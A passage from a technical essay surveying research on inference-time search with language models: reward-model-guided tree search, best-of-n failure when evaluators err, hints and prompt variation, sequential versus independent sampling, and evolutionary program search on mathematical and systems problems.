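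The experiment closest to a search for a rare answer used a synthetic task in which some partial answers are very hard to evaluate until a later step. VGB found a correct answer faster than step-by-step selection did, and its advantage grew with length. In most of the other tasks, VGB needed more computation. None of the tasks was a difficult reasoning problem.

### Tree search with real process reward models

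Bad evaluator scores hurt tree search more than best-of-n, because tree search uses the scores at every step, while best-of-n uses them only to choose among finished answers. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares the two methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and its companion process reward model.

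| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% |
| Best-scoring of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Best-scoring of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extending the best-scoring partial answer | 46.0% |
| *At least one of 8 answers correct* | *79.8%* |

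No tree search beat best-of-8, although the tree searches generated considerably more text. The best two, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, did not differ significantly from best-of-8. The evaluator's scores were less reliable early in an answer. Their correlation with final correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps before the end. The scores were also less reliable on kinds of problems that the evaluator had not trained on.

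The second and third findings are consistent with each other. This version of Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished answers, and a beam search that keeps four partial answers can retain a good one even if the evaluator ranks it third. The methods that relied on every score did worse. These results come from one model and one evaluator, though Cinquin and colleagues expect the same from other evaluators with similar flaws.

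Whether evaluator-guided search beats ordinary sampling depends on how many answers each produces. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished answer is correct, so the evaluator only guided a beam search and did not choose the final answer. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led ordinary sampling by more than 20 points when each produced one finished answer. Search was behind at 16 answers and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points.

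Even this comparison was unfair in the search's favor, because the beam drew eight candidates for every partial answer it kept. Each of its finished answers therefore took about eight times as much generated text as an ordinary sample. If both methods had generated the same amount of text, the search's early lead would have been smaller and its later deficit larger.

Yu and colleagues studied why searches failed when guided by an evaluator that predicts final success. They completed each partial answer 4 or 16 times and called it valid if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the model had produced valid partial answers, but the evaluator dropped all of them. In the rest, the model produced no valid partial answers at some step. The evaluator most often dropped every valid candidate when there were only a few, which is likely when the solution is rare.

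However, these percentages are weak evidence about very rare solutions. If the model would correctly finish a valid partial answer only once in a thousand tries, 16 completions are too few to show that the partial answer is valid. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error by making bad partial answers look valid.

Yu and colleagues also tried a practical version of sometimes ignoring the evaluator. They chose partial answers at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always keeping the top ones. This raised the rate at which the wrapper kept a valid partial answer by 5 to 12 percentage points on difficulty levels missing from the training data.

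Search does better when the scores come from real results. In an experiment in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ideas for improving nanoGPT, a small program for training language models, and the wrapper ran each idea to see how well it worked. With 80 ideas per round, a search that built on earlier results beat best-of-n with the same number of samples from the second round on. The model also learned from the earlier results, so the better evaluator can't explain all of the gain.

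Trained evaluators are improving too. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes an evaluator that was slightly better than Qwen's process reward model at choosing among 8 to 128 finished answers, although Qwen's model had more step-by-step training labels.

### When more samples make best-of-n worse

Best-of-n needs no step scores, but it can still fail if the evaluator overrates a few bad answers. For example, 1% of samples on a problem might be correct, while one in 10,000 is a wrong answer that the reward model scores above everything else. The reward model ranks all other answers properly.

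| Samples | Chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

More samples help at first because they are more likely to include a correct answer. After about 500 samples, adding more mainly raises the chance of including an answer that the evaluator overrates.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the proposing model's answers, and let C be the average density ratio between a target distribution and the proposing model, taken over the target's answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target's average reward by at most

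C/n + √(n × ε²)

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The second term reflects a real loss, because best-of-n loses about that much on some problems constructed to test it. Even with the best n, the loss can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method loses only about ε × √C.

For rare solutions, the more important result is a lower bound on the loss of any method that relies on the same reward model. In the worst case, that loss is at least a quarter of √(C × ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error. If the target is the model's own correct answers, C equals 1/p, where p is the chance that the model samples a correct answer. If p is one in a million, an average squared error of one in a million is enough to lose a quarter of the maximum reward. Rare answers barely affect this average, so it can be that low even when the reward model scores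 the solution completely wrong, as long as it scores the model's usual answers correctly.

Huang and colleagues propose limiting how strongly the wrapper can favor any answer. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each answer's probability by

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where the user sets β, and the wrapper chooses λ so that the new probabilities sum to one. With a small β, no answer can become more than about 1/β times likelier, however many samples the wrapper draws. They prove that with the right β this achieves the best possible loss, up to a constant, and that for any fixed β extra samples never push it below a guaranteed level.

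The same limit restricts what the method can find. If β is 0.001, the method returns a solution with p = 10^-6 only about 0.1% of the time, even if the reward model scores it perfectly. A smaller β would return such solutions more often but give less protection against overrated answers. The right value depends on ε and C, which users rarely know.

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism with four reward models and thousands of samples per question. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini (best-of-n) made accuracy 5.6% worse than taking a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism made it 0.9% better. With the largest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the figures for InferenceTimePessimism use the best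 β for each task.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Unit tests give a pass or fail result and tend to miss errors that nobody thought to test for. One program that Stroebl and colleagues examined was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

If a wrapper draws programs until one passes, and q is the chance that a sample is wrong but passes anyway, the program it returns is correct with probability

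p / (p + q)

This formula doesn't include the number of samples. A larger budget raises the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is right.

Stroebl and colleagues had models write programs for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple Python problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much larger sets of tests to judge whether those programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some weak models, a program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single untested program from GPT-4o. Those models can't match GPT-4o by generating more programs unless the tests improve.

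The best number of attempts was often small. When a correct program earned 1 point and a wrong one that passed the evaluator lost 4, the four models in one comparison did best with at most five attempts per problem. Models usually solve the easy problems in the first few attempts, so further attempts mostly go to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Evaluator errors matter most when correct solutions are rare. If one sample in a million is correct and one in 100,000 is a wrong program that passes, only about 9% of passing programs are correct. The search would have found a solution but couldn't tell it apart from the wrong programs that passed. A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts only valid proofs, although someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one.

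### Not generating a solution and not recognizing it

A search can fail because the model never produces a correct answer or because it produces one that the evaluator does not select. Hong and colleagues studied both causes of failure for rare correct answers.

First, they tracked how reinforcement learning changed the probability of individual correct answers. They sampled 64 answers to each MATH500 problem from Qwen2.5-7B, then trained the model on them for 300 steps with GRPO. The two most likely correct answers to each problem became about 1.6 times as likely as before, while the two least likely became about 0.3 times as likely. On problems with only one or two correct answers among the 64, those answers became about 0.4 times as likely.

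Hong and colleagues conclude that training makes the model forget how to solve hard problems. Their measurements don't quite establish this, because they track how likely the model is to write exact texts. A model can become less likely to write one particular solution while its total chance of solving the problem, p, goes up.

The proposed explanation is that reinforcing some answers lowers the probability of every answer that training doesn't sample. The derivation assumes that reinforcing one answer leaves the scores of the others unchanged, which isn't generally true of a neural network. The tracked answers also came from the training pool.

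They then took the MATH500 problems that a GRPO-trained version of the model had failed in all 16 attempts. For each problem, they sampled 16 answers from the model without GRPO training and had different evaluators pick one, without tree search. Random picks were correct 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for two standard kinds of trained evaluator and 6.9% for their own evaluator.

These percentages fit a set of 58 problems, of which the standard evaluators solved one and the new evaluator solved four. Random choice would solve 1.6 on average, so the finding that standard evaluators do worse than chance rests on a difference of less than one problem, and the new evaluator's lead over them rests on three problems.

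The idea behind the evaluator is still plausible. The evaluator scores a partial answer by adding up the scores of the continuations seen in training, where a correct ending counts 10 and a wrong one 0.1, so one success outweighs many failures. On problems where at most two of the 16 answers were correct, it picked a correct one 27.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random choice.

The published figures make it possible to separate the two kinds of failure:

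| Test | No correct answer among the samples | Correct answer sampled but not chosen | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinquin and colleagues, 8 samples | 20% | 7% | 73% |
| Hong and colleagues, all of MATH500, 16 samples | 11% | 14% | 75% |
| Hong and colleagues, problems the trained model failed, 16 samples | 81% | 12% | 7% |

The first column shrinks as the number of samples grows, so it is not a fixed property of the model. When Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem on MATH, nearly all the remaining failures were of the second kind.

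A better evaluator can help only with the cases in the second column. With a perfect evaluator, the wrapper would have solved 11 of the 58 problems in Hong and colleagues' hardest set. None of the 16 samples was correct on the other 47, so the wrapper would have to draw many more samples or get the model to propose something different.

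## How changing the prompt during a search changes what the model proposes

A wrapper can get different proposals from the same model by changing the prompt. It can add a hint, a failed attempt, an error message from a test or one of the model's earlier results. Systems that evolve programs, for example, add their best programs so far. The success probability p is defined for a fixed prompt, so each change gives a new p, which may be far higher or lower.

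### The bound with many prompts

Suppose the wrapper draws n samples, the first from prompt c₁, the second from c₂ and so on, and p(c) is the chance of success from prompt c. If the prompts don't depend on earlier samples, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p(c₁)) × … × (1 − p(c_n)) ≤ p(c₁) + … + p(c_n)

The chance that the search succeeds is at most the sum of each proposal's probability of success under its prompt. If all the prompts are the same, this sum is n × p, the earlier limit for repeated sampling. If the prompts differ, the original p no longer limits the chance of success. When the wrapper writes later prompts in response to earlier results, the bound still holds if the sum is averaged over all the ways the search could go.

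New prompts can also waste samples. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) compare dividing a fixed number of samples evenly among several hints with using them all on the original prompt. The hints do better exactly when the average of −log(1 − p) over the hints is higher than its value for the original prompt, where p is the probability that a single sample succeeds. When p is small, this nearly amounts to the hints having a higher average success probability than the original prompt.

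Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand samples, so a hundred samples give it a 9.5% chance of solving it at least once. If ten hints share the hundred samples equally, and one raises the success rate per sample to 5% while the other nine never produce a solution, the chance rises to 40%. If the good hint raises the rate only to 0.5%, the chance falls to 4.9%. The rarer the solution is without hints, the more useless hints a search can include and still do better. If the model solves the problem once in a million samples, using hints breaks even when only one in 50,000 raises the rate to 5%, not counting the work of writing them.

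### A lemma that makes the problem easy

Suppose a model proves a theorem once in a million samples when the prompt contains only the statement. It produces a certain lemma (an intermediate result) in one sample in 200, and with that lemma in the prompt, it proves the theorem in 5% of samples. A wrapper that recognizes the lemma and adds it to the prompt needs about 200 samples to get the lemma and another 20 to prove the theorem, or 220 instead of a million. If the prompt never changed, the n × p limit would give 220 samples at most a 0.022% chance of success.

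A lemma can help the model more when it is stated in the prompt than when it appears in the middle of an answer, where the model may write it as an aside during a failed attempt and then carry on with another plan. If every correct proof uses the lemma, the model finishes the proof in only one in 5,000 of the samples where the lemma appears, compared with one in 20 when a fresh prompt states the lemma as an established fact. These figures are therefore consistent, even though one in 200 times 5% is one in 4,000, which is 250 times higher than p.

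The saving therefore has two sources, and either one alone is worth a lot:

| | Wrapper can't recognize the lemma | Wrapper recognizes the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Model continues its own text | 1,000,000 samples | 5,200 samples |
| Wrapper puts the lemma in a new prompt | 5,300 samples | 220 samples |

Step-by-step selection under a fixed prompt takes 5,200 samples. In the search that takes 5,300, the wrapper takes one candidate lemma from every sample, right or wrong, and attempts the theorem six times with each. The wrapper needs a reliable check on finished proofs but doesn't have to judge whether a lemma is right. It must, however, be able to pick out one candidate per sample. If each sample contained ten statements that might be the lemma, the search would take about 43,000 samples.

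A proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true, but most true statements don't help prove the theorem. Recognizing a useful lemma therefore requires a step evaluator, and step evaluators make errors.

*QuestA* (2025) contains a similar result for reinforcement learning. When the prompt includes part of a solution, the number of samples that training needs to find a full solution depends on the model's probability of success with that hint rather than without it.

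### How much hints help in practice

Hints based on a known answer can help a model solve problems it would otherwise fail. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested a series of models on GSM8K. Those trained with less than about 10^22 arithmetic operations scored close to zero. When the prompt included a worked solution with half its words hidden, even a model trained with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%.

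*Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model increasingly long portions of a reasoning trace as hints and found that on 68–75% of problems, adding a step could turn a success back into a failure. A few pivotal steps mattered more than the length of the hint.

Hints also help current models. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55.3% of 38 puzzles with the hints that came with them and 44.7% without, a difference of four puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 50.0% of 40 puzzles with hints and 35.0% without, a difference of six.

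A search has no such helper, so the more relevant question is whether models can write useful hints themselves. Labiad and colleagues took 1,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed in all of 128 attempts, and gave it another 128 attempts at each with different prompts:

| What the prompts added to the question | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0% |
| Ten generic hints, such as "work backwards" | 22.6% |
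| Hints written for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Hints from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model | 28.9% |
| Hints from an untrained 32-billion-parameter model | 33.8% |
| Hints from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write them | 39.2% |

The first row is above zero because p isn't necessarily tiny after 128 failures. The 33.8% result is the closest to a pure test of changing the prompt, because the hints came from a model that had no special training and was the same size and family as the one answering. The 39.2% result also reflects what the small model learned from being rewarded for hints that led to correct answers. Only 0.44% of the trained model's hints gave the answer away.

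The grader compared only final answers, so some of the gain could come from the hints making the guesses more varied. Hints for the wrong problem also vary the text, so they partly control for this, and they added only about five points.

Labiad and colleagues also found that an earlier hint method had appeared to work because it was compared with a weak baseline. The original comparison used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p threshold of 0.5 for the plain samples, and that threshold discards up to half the probability at every token. When both methods used a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.95, the hint method's advantage on MATH500 disappeared.

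### Puzzles with several right answers

A model that rarely gives a certain solution may be unable to find it, or may tend to find another one first. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) separate these cases using puzzles whose solutions they could list in full. In one set, five items each take a different one of five values, and facts such as "E₁ is not in V₂" leave exactly two, four or six valid arrangements. For the second set, they removed clues from logic puzzles written in ordinary language until each had two to four solutions.

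Six open-weight models each attempted every puzzle 32 times, with instructions that any valid solution would do. All six repeatedly returned one solution more often than the others. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common solution's share of the valid answers was 28 to 47 percentage points higher than it would have been under uniform sampling. The most common solution was often the same across models.

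Hou and Tang then added clues that ruled out every solution but one. In the three models they studied most closely, the least common of six solutions appeared in only 4 to 10% of responses to requests without clues. When clues singled out a solution, the models gave it 95 to 100% of the time, however rare it had been. Two models added later answered all 2,304 requests with clues correctly.

On the puzzles with five items, the models' favorite answers tended to match the first solution that a simple search would reach if it started with the item that had the fewest possible values and tried those values in the order listed. This match doesn't show that the models compute their answers this way.

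If order determines which solution a model finds first, shuffling the order should lead it to find others. Hou and Tang randomly relabeled the values and shuffled the facts for each request, then translated the answers back. They measured breadth, the effective number of different solutions as a share of all that exist. A model that splits its answers evenly between two of four solutions has a breadth of 50%. Shuffling raised breadth by 28 to 43 points on the first set of puzzles and 13 to 31 on the second. Telling the model to search in a randomly chosen order had a similar effect. Telling it to choose a solution at random changed breadth by only −3 to +2 points on the first set, and raising the temperature added 2 to 7 points in the three main models.

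Shuffling did not help on every task. When asked to find a meeting time, most models favored the earliest possible slot, and shuffling the participants and their busy periods made no difference.

The clue experiment provides little evidence about very rare solutions. A clue makes the puzzle easier as well as pointing to one solution, and its writer must already know that solution. Shuffling avoids both problems, but the solutions it brought out were never very rare. Five items and five values allow only 120 arrangements, so a random guess would find a given solution 0.8% of the time. A solution with a 4% share has a 98% chance of appearing within a hundred ordinary samples. The experiment does show that a solution's low frequency under one prompt can reflect the model's tendencies rather than the solution's difficulty.

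### Varied plans and themes in code generation

Programming problems are a harder test because nobody hands the model a clue. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, built a wrapper, PlanSearch, that varies the plan before the model writes any code:

1. Ask the model for several observations about the problem, usually three to six.
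2. Put single observations and pairs of them into new prompts, and ask for further observations that build on them.
3. Ask for a plan based on each resulting set, then tell the model that the plan is wrong and ask for another.
4. Have the model turn each plan into pseudocode and then into a program.

Many of the observations are false, and PlanSearch doesn't check them. It uses them to make the prompts differ. On recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench, 200 plain samples per problem from Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 55.6% of the problems, and 200 programs from PlanSearch covered 77.0%. For GPT-4o, coverage rose from 60.6% to 73.0%. PlanSearch generates much more text per program, but Wang and colleagues report that it also covers more problems than plain sampling when both use the same amount of computation, once that amount is large enough.

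Another of their experiments suggests why. They had GPT-4o-mini write five plans for each of 75 problems and 25 programs for each plan. The success rates for individual plans clustered toward 0% and 100%. More programs written from a bad plan will therefore mostly fail, and plain sampling tends to produce the same few plans.

PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single sample, because a more varied set of plans includes more bad ones. It also did little for o1-mini, a model that already reasons at length before answering. Coverage with 200 samples rose from 90.8% to 91.3%, though o1-mini had less room to improve.

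Even irrelevant text can help. Light, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SFS*, had GPT-3.5 write ten programs for each HumanEval problem and varied only the theme of the instructions:

| Theme | Problems solved by at least one of ten programs |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 81.9% |
| Personalities, such as a perfectionist | 87.5% |
| Coding styles, such as brevity | 88.1% |

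"Jabberwocky" contains no information about programming, so its gain must come from variety alone. But the plain samples were nearly identical, so freer sampling might have produced some of the same gain, as with the earlier hint method.

Their full method, Scattered Forest Search, starts from several varied programs and asks the model for different directions in which to improve each one. It covered 89.0% of the problems with ten programs each, but only 78.1% when Light and colleagues removed the varied directions and themes. On the much harder CodeContests, the full method covered 6.06%, against 3.03% for plain sampling. These relative gains are large, but they come from very few programs per problem and don't show how either method would do on problems that remain unsolved after 10,000 plain samples.

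### One long chain or many short ones

A model that reasons before answering keeps changing its own prompt, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. In a long chain of reasoning, the model can therefore build on its earlier results, which it can't do across separate short chains.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let Me Think!* that changing the prompt during a search can make an exponential difference. In their task, the model must say which of two end points connects to a given start in a network of two separate pieces. In one version, the route passes through a series of junctions, each linked to the next by a short path of length l and a long one of length 2l. Nothing at the junction shows which path is shorter.

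The proof uses a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbors of one point. If there are d such stretches, a chain with somewhat more than 2ld steps almost always succeeds. A chain with somewhat fewer than 1.5ld steps has to guess right at an unusual number of junctions, so its advantage over a coin flip shrinks exponentially with d. A majority vote among such short chains then needs exponentially many of them. (A separate theorem covers actual transformers, but only for chains of constant length, and it rests on an unproved assumption from complexity theory.)

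Small models showed the same pattern. Models that had learned to write only the shortest route succeeded about as often as random turns would, which is once in 768 tries on networks with d = 5. A model that had learned to write out a full search, including dead ends, solved these networks every time.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. They showed each model its previous answer, or all of its previous answers, and asked it to answer again, for up to eight rounds. This did worse than drawing the same number of independent samples.

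They tested three explanations for the gap between sequential and independent answers. Using the same method to choose among both kinds of answers did not close it. The longer prompt did not explain it either, because adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy unchanged at about 62%. The remaining explanation was that the models explored less when they could see earlier answers. They reasoned more briefly, and their new answers resembled the old ones. For example, Qwen3-14B repeated the wrong answer 147 with almost the same argument, when the right answer was 735.

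Both results can hold because the extra length has a different effect in each experiment. In the network task, each step reveals something new about the route, and the short chains end before they can finish it. Gu and colleagues let every independent sample reason for as long as it needed. Their extra rounds added a finished and often wrong answer to the prompt, which can push p below its original value. When they instead added new information, errors from the hidden tests, sequential sampling caught up with independent sampling for two of the three models.

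The comparison also depends on whether the two methods get the same number of tokens or the same number of answers. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave both the same number of tokens, and refining earlier answers beat a majority vote in 95.6% of their configurations. Gu and colleagues gave both the same number of answers, which gives independent sampling more tokens if the later sequential answers are shorter.

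Majority voting discards rare solutions, so coverage, the share of problems solved at any point, is the better measure for them. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) found that sequential search with one model did not consistently beat independent sampling on coverage. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of searches had settled by the fourth round into a group of similar answers that they rarely left.

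Switching at random among three models between calls made this less common and raised coverage 3.3 percentage points above independent sampling. In the main experiments, the independent samples came from the same mixture of models, so the gain came from letting one model build on another's answers. The gain is small, but it is direct evidence that changing prompts can reach solutions that the same number of independent samples would miss.

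### Is this still reweighting?

A skeptic can reply that the model wrote the lemma, the plans and the earlier attempts itself, so the search still only selects from what the model produces. For a search that asks for a hint h and then for an answer y, the probability of the answer is

P(y) = Σ π(h | request for a hint) × π(y | question and h), with the sum running over all hints

Light and colleagues describe their search with a formula of this kind, in which both factors are the model's own probabilities. The two calls therefore form a new sampler with its own success probability, which in the lemma example is 1/200 × 1/20 = 1/4,000. As with best-of-n, repeating the pair of calls n times can multiply that chance by at most n. If the search is over whole transcripts, including every intermediate text, the skeptic is right that the wrapper only reweights them.

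But the original p is the probability that the model finds the lemma and finishes the proof in one sample, without anyone asking for the lemma separately or restating it in a clean prompt, so it doesn't determine the probability of such a transcript. A wrapper that does these things changes the distribution that candidate answers are sampled from, and the expected number of samples is no longer 1/p. It now depends on how likely the lemma is under the prompt that asks for it, and how likely the proof is under the prompt that contains it. If the wrapper can recognize the lemma, the expected total is the sum of the waiting times for the two steps rather than their product.

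The skeptic's argument fails completely when part of the prompt comes from outside the model. If a solution depends on a ten-digit number that a program prints, a model without information about the number would guess it about once in ten billion tries. A wrapper can run the program once and paste the result into the prompt. Test errors and proof-checker messages also add information from outside the model.

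Some solutions remain hard to find even when the search changes the prompt. A lemma that is extremely rare under every prompt the wrapper tries still takes many samples to find, however well the model could use it afterwards. A prompt that contains the solution would make success nearly certain, but finding that prompt means solving the original problem. The method saves work only if there are useful intermediate prompts that the wrapper can reach with a reasonable amount of compute.

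## Evidence from systems that evolve programs and work on open problems

Several wrappers have found new mathematical results. The best-known ones evolve programs by showing a model some of its earlier programs and asking for better ones. The prompt therefore changes during the search, and the search relies on an evaluator that gives graded scores. A new result alone doesn't show that any of this was necessary, because the same model might have found it in as many independent samples. In 2026, several groups compared these searches with the same number of independent samples.

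### How program evolution works

FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, repeat the same basic steps:

1. Keep a collection of programs and their scores.
2. Put some of the better programs into a prompt and ask the model to improve on them.
3. Run the new program and score its output.
4. Add it to the collection and start again.

FunSearch found new mathematical constructions by searching over language-model proposals. AlphaEvolve extended the method to algorithms and hardware kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Oved, Pony and colleagues describe both developments in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026).

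A common test is to pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The model writes a program that outputs the centers and radii, and a short script checks that no circles overlap. People had reached a sum of 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.636. Problems like this have no fixed target, so success means beating a chosen score, and p is the chance that one sample does so.

Asking a model for programs instead of answers already makes some rare answers much easier to reach. Erdős's minimum overlap problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. A suitable list of numbers proves an upper bound on a constant in this problem. The best list in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) has 600 entries. A model would practically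 never write those 600 numbers directly, but it may quite often write a program that finds a good list by numerical optimization. Each program could run for ten minutes, so a single sample could contain a long search.

### Independent programs at the same cost

Independent sampling often does about as well as program evolution on the same budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The second drew independent programs and kept the best. The third worked in rounds and showed the model earlier programs that had run without errors, chosen at random regardless of score.

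The independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with rounds did so on six. The comparison is only rough evidence about any one problem, because ShinkaEvolve ran once on each.

The results were different for the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its setup, so it is unclear which of these caused the gap.

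Gideoni and colleagues found that human choices about the setup often mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The prompt also affected results. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result in all three runs with an expert prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

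A larger study corrected for a hidden cost. Evolution puts earlier programs into every prompt, so each new program takes more tokens than an independent sample does. Oved and colleagues measured this with GPT-5 mini on five tasks and three evolution methods, using 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination. A step of evolution cost about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. They then compared the best program from each side at equal numbers of tokens, with up to 8,000 independent samples:

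| Task | Evolution's lead over independent samples | Gain from the last doubling of independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles (spreading out points) | 23% to 28% | 1.37% |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 0.00% |
| Sending data between cloud regions | −1% to 5% | 3.63% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% | 0.44% |
| Scheduling work for language models | 0% | 0.38% |

They conclude that a fresh sample is almost as good as an evolved program on every task but the first. That is useful to someone who wants a decent program with little computation, but programs with similar scores can differ greatly in how rarely the model samples them. In circle packing, a total of 2.541 is unremarkable and 2.636 is a record, yet they differ by less than 4%. Independent sampling had also stopped improving on that task, so doubling the number of samples a few more times wouldn't have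 closed even a small gap. On the Heilbronn task, closing a 23% gap at 1.37% per doubling would take about 15 doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many samples.

The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out. By then, evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded steps and was still improving, so Oved and colleagues describe its leads as lower bounds.

The most impressive result came from errors in the evaluator. One evolved program for scheduling transactions scored five times as high as the best independent sample because the scoring script accepted a schedule with only 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues required all 300, the evolutionary method's lead fell to 2%.

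Single runs are a poor guide to which evolution method is best. On one task in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the method that looked worst with one run was the best with forty.

Some results favor evolution even on small budgets. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. With 64 programs per run, evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few programs. The comparison gave both methods the same number of programs, not the same number of tokens, which favors evolution if its prompts are longer. But if repeated prompting has nearly stopped improving, a few times as many samples might not help it much.

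### Training the model during the search

TTT-Discover, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also changes the proposing model. In each of 50 rounds on a single problem, it picks eight of its earlier solutions as starting points, has the model write 64 attempts to improve each one, and trains the model on the results. It picks the starting points with a version of the PUCT rule that uses the best score reached from a solution instead of the average.

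Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with reward R a training weight of

e^(βR) / (the average of e^(βR) over all attempts from that starting point)

where a larger β favors the best attempts more strongly. If 63 attempts earn a reward of 1, one earns 2 and β is 5, the best attempt gets about 70% of the total weight.

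The 50 rounds produce 25,600 samples. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared them with 25,600 independent samples from the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The table shows the overlap problem and two other problems about inequalities:

| Method | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
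|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Best of 25,600 independent samples | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

On the overlap problem, independent sampling beat AlphaEvolve's record, so repeated sampling from some model can find a result that is new to mathematics. AlphaEvolve used a different model, however, so evolution may still have been needed when it set the record. On the first inequality, independent sampling didn't match the best human result, which both OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover beat. The limit on text length cut off many of OpenEvolve's answers, so it might have done better with a higher limit.

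The clearest evidence about which parts of the search matter comes from a programming contest to make one calculation run fast on a graphics chip. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of TTT-Discover and kept the number of samples the same:

| Training during the search | Starts from earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Favors the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
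| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Raises the average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favors the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |
| *Best human program* | | *1,371* |

When the search started from earlier solutions, the best time fell by 61% without any training, while training without earlier solutions cut it by less than 2%. Only training combined with earlier solutions beat the best human program. These figures come from one task, but the differences are large.

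The nature of the task may explain this. The winning programs merged several operations to avoid moving data back and forth, used less precise numbers, and used an existing library for the main multiplication. An independent sample has to include all these improvements at once, while a search that starts from earlier programs can add them one at a time. In the overlap problem, a single sample can achieve most of the improvement with one well-chosen optimization program.

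*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tried a simpler form of training during the search, with 320 samples in total, and found that performance peaked after one or two training steps. It also criticizes TTT-Discover for not giving independent sampling the same amount of computation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave both methods the same number of samples, but training requires additional computation.

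### Splicing answers together

Biological evolution also recombines genes from two parents. Similarly, a program wrapped around a language model can combine parts of different answers, and the result may be one the model would never have written in a single response.
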